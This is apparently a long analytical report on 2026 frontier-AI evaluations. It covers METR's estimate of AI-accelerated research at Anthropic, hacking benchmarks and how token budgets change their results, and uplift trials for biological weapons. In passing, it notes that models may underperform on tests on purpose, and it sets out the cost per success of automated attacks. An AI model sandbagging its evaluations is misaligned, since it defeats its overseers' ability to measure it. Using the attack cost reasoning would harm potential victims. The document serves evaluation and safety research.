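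METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since an estimate just below the threshold that could easily be off by several tenths is almost no evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

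The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, again found no sustained doubling due to AI. It put the speedup at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.)

### METR's estimate from internal records

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing and staff numbers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it mostly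 assessed other people's test results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

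The part of this that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, this version places about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, on one scale. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 10 points a year until October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's results varied with how it analyzed the data.

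| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The much wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these fit the data about equally well. As with Epoch's index, the distances between models depend on the curve the analyst assumes, so any measured acceleration does too. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 129, progress looks 1.9 times as fast in the second year. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but put the best one at 122, which would reduce the ratio to 1.2.

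METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. The early scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the increase look larger than it is.

Unreleased models strengthened the evidence for acceleration. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed in August an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than its best released model and that it didn't plan to release. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so it could place internal and public models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress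 jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. With the internal models added, that explanation no longer fits the data, and the estimate rises to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase, but it was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

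Taken literally, these figures imply that AI alone has less than doubled the pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That meets the threshold if "plausibly due to AI" only requires AI to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to produce the whole doubling.

Employees reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A 12-fold speedup in a person's own work is also compatible with a much smaller overall effect. Suppose a research project used to spend half its time on hands-on work and half waiting for training runs. If the hands-on half becomes 12 times faster and the waiting doesn't change,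 the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54 percent, of its former time, which makes it 1.85 times as fast.

AI may also change which experiments people try. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Whether ten quick experiments are more useful than two carefully chosen ones depends on the researchers' judgement, and models were weakest at judgement in METR's November tests.

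### How the threshold came to be met

The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR's headline figure was for well-specified tasks, but the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace in that earlier period had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

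Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed. She compared METR's public findings with the wording of the policy, without having worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Anyone can check her reading, since both documents are public. But it requires treating faster progress on well-specified tasks as faster progress overall, and METR's evidence on messier work gives some reason to hesitate.

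That same week, Anthropic had said in its stock-market listing papers that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it covers progress that the company either observes or expects.

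Anthropic reached the same conclusion as Cotra four days later, without agreeing that current models had crossed the line. No new model test came between the two statements. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which makes the expectation reasonable. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check that part of the forecast.

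A forecast is arguably the right basis for an early warning. A company that waits until it has measured a doubling over a sustained period will learn about it late, when its newest models may already be contributing much more than the ones it measured. But an announcement based on a forecast depends on the company's expectations, which outsiders have little evidence to test.

### Blocked or unable

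Outside testers usually work with public models, which often have filters. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes how classifiers on Fable 5 detect attempts to use it for cybersecurity. Fable 5 also had filters that Anthropic had not disclosed. These led to a dispute because outside testers couldn't tell whether the model was unable to do a task or a filter had blocked it.

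A filter that blocks some attempts can lower a model's score substantially. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks and it completes 60, but a filter stopped it on 30 of the others. The model completed 60 of the 70 tasks it was allowed to attempt, or 86 percent. A tester who doesn't know about the filter will report 60 percent and may conclude that the model is well below a threshold. If the tester knows about the filter, they can count the blocked attempts separately or ask the developer for a version without it.

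Both 60 and 86 percent are correct, but they measure different things. To find out what a member of the public could do with Fable 5, testers should keep its filters on. Anthropic's own researchers may use a version without filters, so a test of how much a model speeds up research inside the company should leave them off. A model may also underperform on purpose.

Outside tests may not reveal much about a threshold like Anthropic's, even when they use the right version of the model. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that METR's external testing was consistent with its own assessment. When METR saw the company's internal records that autumn, it judged that the pace had probably about doubled. The two findings are compatible, since a model can fall well short of replacing researchers and still help them work much faster. The records were better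 evidence of what was happening to the company, because the tests mainly addressed what the model could do.

### Relying on the developer's judgement

Developers have good reasons to use judgement. Their clearest tests have saturated, so they need another way to tell whether a new model is better. Staff who use a model every day may notice things that no benchmark covers, such as whether it picks sensible experiments. A company also has to decide what to do with a model before anyone has built a better test.

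A reader can't tell a careful judgement from a careless one if both appear as a single sentence in a report. For example, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier research by METR had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

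A small survey is weak evidence even when every respondent agrees. If 20 employees all say that a model couldn't replace a colleague, the rule of three implies that up to about 15 percent of the workforce might still think it could. Even if the whole workforce were surveyed, employees could be wrong about what the model can do.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered full automation of research but not the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. By November, that possibility was the main issue.

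METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion in February's report, because other evidence supported it. METR's own evaluations of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, indicated that it couldn't carry out research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. If METR had seen only the evidence Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed.

The November assessment was harder to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and where they affected its conclusions, but said that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies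 how to speed up. This is a serious reason, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research would spread the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect a valuable trade secret, and without seeing the evidence, outsiders can't tell how much of it would be dangerous to publish.

For its assessment, METR needed internal benchmark scores, the dates when employees started using each model, figures for computing and staff, and people who could explain them. An evaluator with access only to the latest public model would have had none of these. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse any request and decided what readers would see.

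Someone other than Anthropic could make that last decision. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz favours a subpoena so that Congress can see METR's full assessment. Legislators could then read the evidence on bottlenecks without Anthropic having to show it to competitors.

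## Hacking tests and the effect of the effort allowed

Hacking is easier to test than automated research, because a computer can usually check whether an attack worked. A tester hides a short string of text on a practice machine, and a model that reports the string has almost certainly broken in. The score doesn't show how much work the tester let the model do before stopping it, and in 2026 that limit had a very large effect on results.

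### From puzzles to simulated networks

The shortest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver looks for a hidden string called a flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a private set of self-contained puzzles at four levels, from puzzles for technical people who aren't security specialists to puzzles for experts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. These times let AISI calculate time horizons much as METR does, though it mostly reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

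Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes about fifteen benchmarks, including CyberGym, which gives a model descriptions of 1,507 old flaws and asks it to crash each faulty program. A crash counts only if the same attack doesn't crash the repaired version. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in a web browser's engine and scores each on a 16-step scale, so partial progress earns some credit.

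The longest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a chain of steps. AISI has two. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has 7 steps. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, and nobody defends the network. Finishing a range is good evidence that a model can attack a small, unguarded network, but much weaker evidence that it can attack a bank with a security team.

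Scoring rules also differ. Most of these benchmarks report how often a model succeeds in a single attempt, but for its puzzles OpenAI reports how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five would score 20 percent under the first rule and 93 percent under the second. The second rule is closer to the situation of an attacker who can keep trying undetected.

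### Tests that lasted a few months

At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios built by the security company Irregular, according to the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 29.2 percent and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7 percent.

AI agents had already beaten easier tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). By late 2025, his team had dismissed the benchmarks as "useless".

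AISI's private puzzles stayed hard for only a little longer. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved five of them on every attempt. Both models worked under a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per puzzle. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time as well, so the puzzles could separate the best models only under the cap. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

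The ranges remained a little harder to complete. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

### The same models with twenty times the budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, examined how such caps affect results. AISI gave models very large compute budgets and recorded how their scores grew as they used more. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

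In the technical paper behind it, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), each model made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. When a run grew too long for the model's working memory, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could also submit an answer and then try again, in some runs after learning whether the answer was right. For the five tests outside hacking, the table compares the largest budget evaluators typically use with the budget in the study.

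| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

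The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow a lot of tokens on those tests. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a token budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. According to AISI, extra effort helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model writing medical advice has no such check. Hacking should be among the tasks that benefit most, because a model can see whether an attempted break-in worked.

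Performance on hacking tests improved with larger token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues used 71 of AISI's puzzles with a cap of 50 million tokens, and all ten models they compared were still improving when the tokens ran out. In AISI's earlier study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

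The effect on time horizons was larger still. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80 percent horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is shaky because the longest puzzle in the set in May was a 12-hour one. Unless AISI has added longer ones, the figure is an extrapolation with the same weakness as METR's longest horizons. But even 7 hours would be a large increase for models that were otherwise the same.

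A cap shortens the horizon because long tasks use more tokens. For 78 of its own puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A model that used a million tokens for each hour of an expert's work would fail every task longer than two and a half hours under the smaller cap, however good it was, and its results would look just like those of a model that can't handle long tasks.

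The cap also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the year before the study, the trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months under the smaller cap, they would double every two and a half months under the larger one. A government that planned its defences around the slower rate would have them ready too late.

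### Why newer models gained more

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely helped models much in hacking tests. According to AISI's study with Irregular, this was because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches.

A hypothetical example shows how much recovery from mistakes matters. Suppose an old model has a 30 percent chance of making a mistake it can't recover from in every million tokens of work, and a new one has a 3 percent chance. After 2.5 million tokens, 41 percent of the old model's runs have avoided such a mistake, compared with 93 percent of the new one's. After 10 million, the figures are 3 percent and 74 percent. The new model looks about twice as good on the short test and 26 times as good on the long one, even though each model's error rate is the same on both tests.

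McFadyen and colleagues divided the real improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts, reliability is how consistently it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. On the hacking puzzles, newer models did better on all three, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder puzzles. Newer models gain more from a large budget mainly because they can solve tasks that older models couldn't, some of which take a long time. Efficiency isn't the main reason, since it improved less consistently on the other tests.

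The improvement was uneven, as usual. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

### Low scores and the price of effort

A score at one budget is therefore one point on a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower limit on what the model can do, so a low score can't rule out the ability. Gwern's rule that sampling can't prove the absence of knowledge applies to token budgets as well as prompts. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported, correctly but misleadingly, that every model failed.

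A curve that flattens at a low level is better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve did this on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues think the model had reached the limit of its ability, but they warn that different tools or a different way of using the tokens might have helped it get further.

So far, prices give little reason to think that expense will keep people from using these abilities. AISI's runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, on the two ranges, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59 percent and required no particular expertise from the person running the model.

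The objection gets stronger at higher success rates, because each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that continued, reaching 60 percent would take about 2.4 billion tokens, or around $480 a run at AISI's average price. A criminal with one valuable target could easily afford that, but attacking a thousand targets would cost about $480,000.

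Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. In the example, this is about $33 at the smaller budget and $800 at the larger. An attacker would do better to repeat the smaller-budget run, as long as its failures are due to bad luck and not too few tokens. In the real data, cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose as the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong.

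Evaluators might be able to defend a claim that includes a cost limit. "This model can't break into such a network for less than $1,000" is easier to test than "this model can't break into such a network". But the price of tokens keeps falling, so the claim would need an expiry date.

### Small models and the Mythos flaws

Testers can help a model in other ways than by allowing it more tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave only selected organisations access so they could repair their programs first. The security firm AISLE, which runs its own flaw-finding system, thought the model was getting too much of the credit.

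Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by the firm AISLE. The firm took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the piece of code containing each one, and gave that code to eight small or cheap models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the most prominent flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only one model worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, rated the OpenBSD code as sound. Fort concluded that the system around a model, which decides where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model.

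Critics replied that deciding where to look was the hard part. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the difference to finding a needle in a haystack versus finding one beside two pieces of straw. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, adds that people often cited AISLE's test as evidence for far more than AISLE had claimed. Fort had said plainly that the test didn't show small models searching a whole program by themselves.

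After someone pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD that its developers had fixed, AISLE gave six models both versions of the code, three times each. The models correctly flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also raised a false alarm about the repaired version in 12 of 18. The perfect score on the faulty version doesn't show that the models could tell the two apart, because a model that flags nearly all code would get the same score.

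Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model flags all ten along with two-thirds of the rest. The model's users would have to read 667 reports for each real flaw. The false-positive rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function looks almost the same as the faulty one and the prompt may have made the models more likely to report a flaw. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes on either version, but it wrongly reported a flaw in simple, harmless code that AISLE had used in another test.

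In the comments on the essay, Fort objected that critics were confusing these toy experiments with AISLE's real discoveries. The firm counts more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including some of the most carefully checked software. These discoveries are much better evidence than the tests on isolated snippets, because AISLE's system had to find the relevant code first. They support Fort's claim that good results don't require Mythos, but they aren't evidence that small models are enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, inside a system that experts had built.

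Anthropic's evidence has a similar gap. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and that much extra searching might have found many flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI takes this result as a sign that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws, but it is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on code that nobody had searched.

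The evidence is clearer on exploiting flaws, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch AI combined its fifteen or so benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AISLE asked its small models how they would exploit a flaw but never had them build and run an attack.

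Small models could recognise some of the flaws, and Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting them. It remained unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them, because neither AISLE's tests on snippets nor Anthropic's project compared models under equal conditions. A fair test would give each model the same large program, the same tools and the same amount of money, then count the confirmed flaws and the false alarms.

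### A model trained without attack material

Hacking ability may not come mainly from studying attacks. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, by leaving attacks out of its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the attacks left in and 33.3 percent for the previous model, Kimi K3.

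Removing the attack material left most of the new model's improvement on K3 intact. It reduced the gain by 9.5 points, from 57.2 to 47.7, or about a sixth. That fraction slightly understates the effect, because percentages bunch together near the top of a test. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and on the S-shaped scale that Epoch AI uses for its index, the improvement shrank by 27 percent.

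The obvious explanation is that hacking depends mostly on skill at programming and at long, independent work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI has drawn the same conclusion from its own tests and sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvement. K3.1 Pro is strong at programming. It scored 65.7 percent on a coding benchmark, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent.

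But the comparison doesn't show what a model would be like if it had never read about attacks. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, so if Moonshot filtered only the new material, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned. K3 may have known a good deal about attacks without being a good enough programmer to carry them out. Some useful material probably also got through the filter, because programmers write a lot about bugs, and an explanation of how to fix a bug often reveals how to exploit it. A cleaner experiment would train two models from scratch, one with the attack material and one without, and compare their programming as well as their hacking.

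Exploiting single flaws is also only part of an attack. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average when the British and American governments tested it on The Last Ones, while the leading US models reached 28.5. Moonshot's test doesn't show how far K3.1 Pro would get.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep its release from extending what freely available models could do, a more modest goal than preventing hacking. On its own test, the released version scored below a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 percent. The uncut version would have scored above it. But the filter gives an evaluator poor grounds for ruling out the ability to hack, because someone who ignored it and guessed from K3.1 Pro's programming score that the model could hack would have been right.

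## Biological and chemical weapons tests and the step to real-world danger

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a practice network, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators instead set written questions, ask experts to judge plans made with a model's help, and measure uplift, which is how much better people with an AI system do at a task than people without one. Inferring a real danger from any of these results requires several further assumptions, and written tests require the most.

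### From exam questions to plans on paper

Models overtook virology experts on written tests some time ago. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images, while the average expert scored 22 percent. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's older o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

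Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from examples of models' guidance that the models could already lead a motivated user to a biological weapon. That conclusion assumes that such users were held back by a lack of knowledge, and that they would know what to ask and notice a wrong answer. Experts write the questions in these tests, using technical terms a beginner might not know. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out another gap: existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory experiments fail and produce ambiguous images.

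Other tests give a model a whole task to do on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three biology tasks that also require software skills, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. The researchers then checked one task in a laboratory, where programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini made a robot assemble DNA correctly. Without such a check, a score can be weak evidence that a model's work would succeed in practice. Anthropic plans to drop one automated design test because its grader may pass designs that wouldn't work in biology and reject some that would.

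In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helps them. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version without the usual refusals, since a refusal could look like inability. They rated its help from 0, no better than textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, but a third gave it 0. Because opinions varied this much, the result depends a lot on which experts the company invited. The method also assumes that an expert can tell whether a plan would work by reading it, and that other users would get similar help.

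Uplift trials avoid the second of those assumptions by recruiting the users in question. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison. But *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the underlying accuracy as about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of the models' knowledge.

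A ratio is even less informative when nearly everyone fails. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical project with either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing open model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. Reflection warns that the result isn't statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Inferring real-world danger from this kind of trial still requires assuming that someone who can write a good plan could carry it out.

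### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until recently, almost nobody had tested that assumption with enough people to learn much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier uplift studies, and the two laboratory trials among them had eight and ten participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without their safety filters. For eight weeks, participants came to a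 laboratory in four-hour sessions and worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless research virus, and measuring genetic material. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the cell growth, DNA assembly, and virus production tasks.

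| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who followed the full programme | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

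The secondary results mostly favoured AI. People who had it grew cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. But only the third row of the table shows a statistically significant difference in success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls this a positive trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

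Participants didn't find the models especially helpful. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell during the trial while the other group's rose. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

### Overstated tests or an outdated trial

The models in the laboratory included o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on written questions, and Zhang's study used models of the same generation. Models of that generation made novices about four times as accurate at a computer but had no clear effect on whether they finished the core laboratory work. On one reading, the written tests had overstated the danger because they measured only knowledge. The novices also needed to keep their cultures sterile and recognise healthy cells, which people may learn better by watching someone. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience.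 Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

The other reading is that the trial was too small and its models are out of date. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence of how hard the work was. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI is unlikely to have been above 13 percent, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent.

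*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat logs and notebooks, and its findings undermine the idea that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, a task done on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded at the bench, or 41 percent, compared with 21 percent if the rate is calculated from the original 56.

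The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Sixty people got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But it shows how one improvement in the computer-based work could have doubled the success rate of a physical task.

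The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It can't show what late-2026 models would do, or what they would do for someone with more training. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Such users are a practical concern, since Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

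Robots might also reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 includes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The laboratory was simulated, so the test does not show how well the model would respond when a real experiment goes wrong.

Even strong uplift in a laboratory wouldn't translate directly into attacks. The trial supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and a real attacker would also need a motive and a way to avoid being caught. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is a guess, but it suggests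 they thought attackers would still face substantial obstacles.

### The judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic assesses new models against two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

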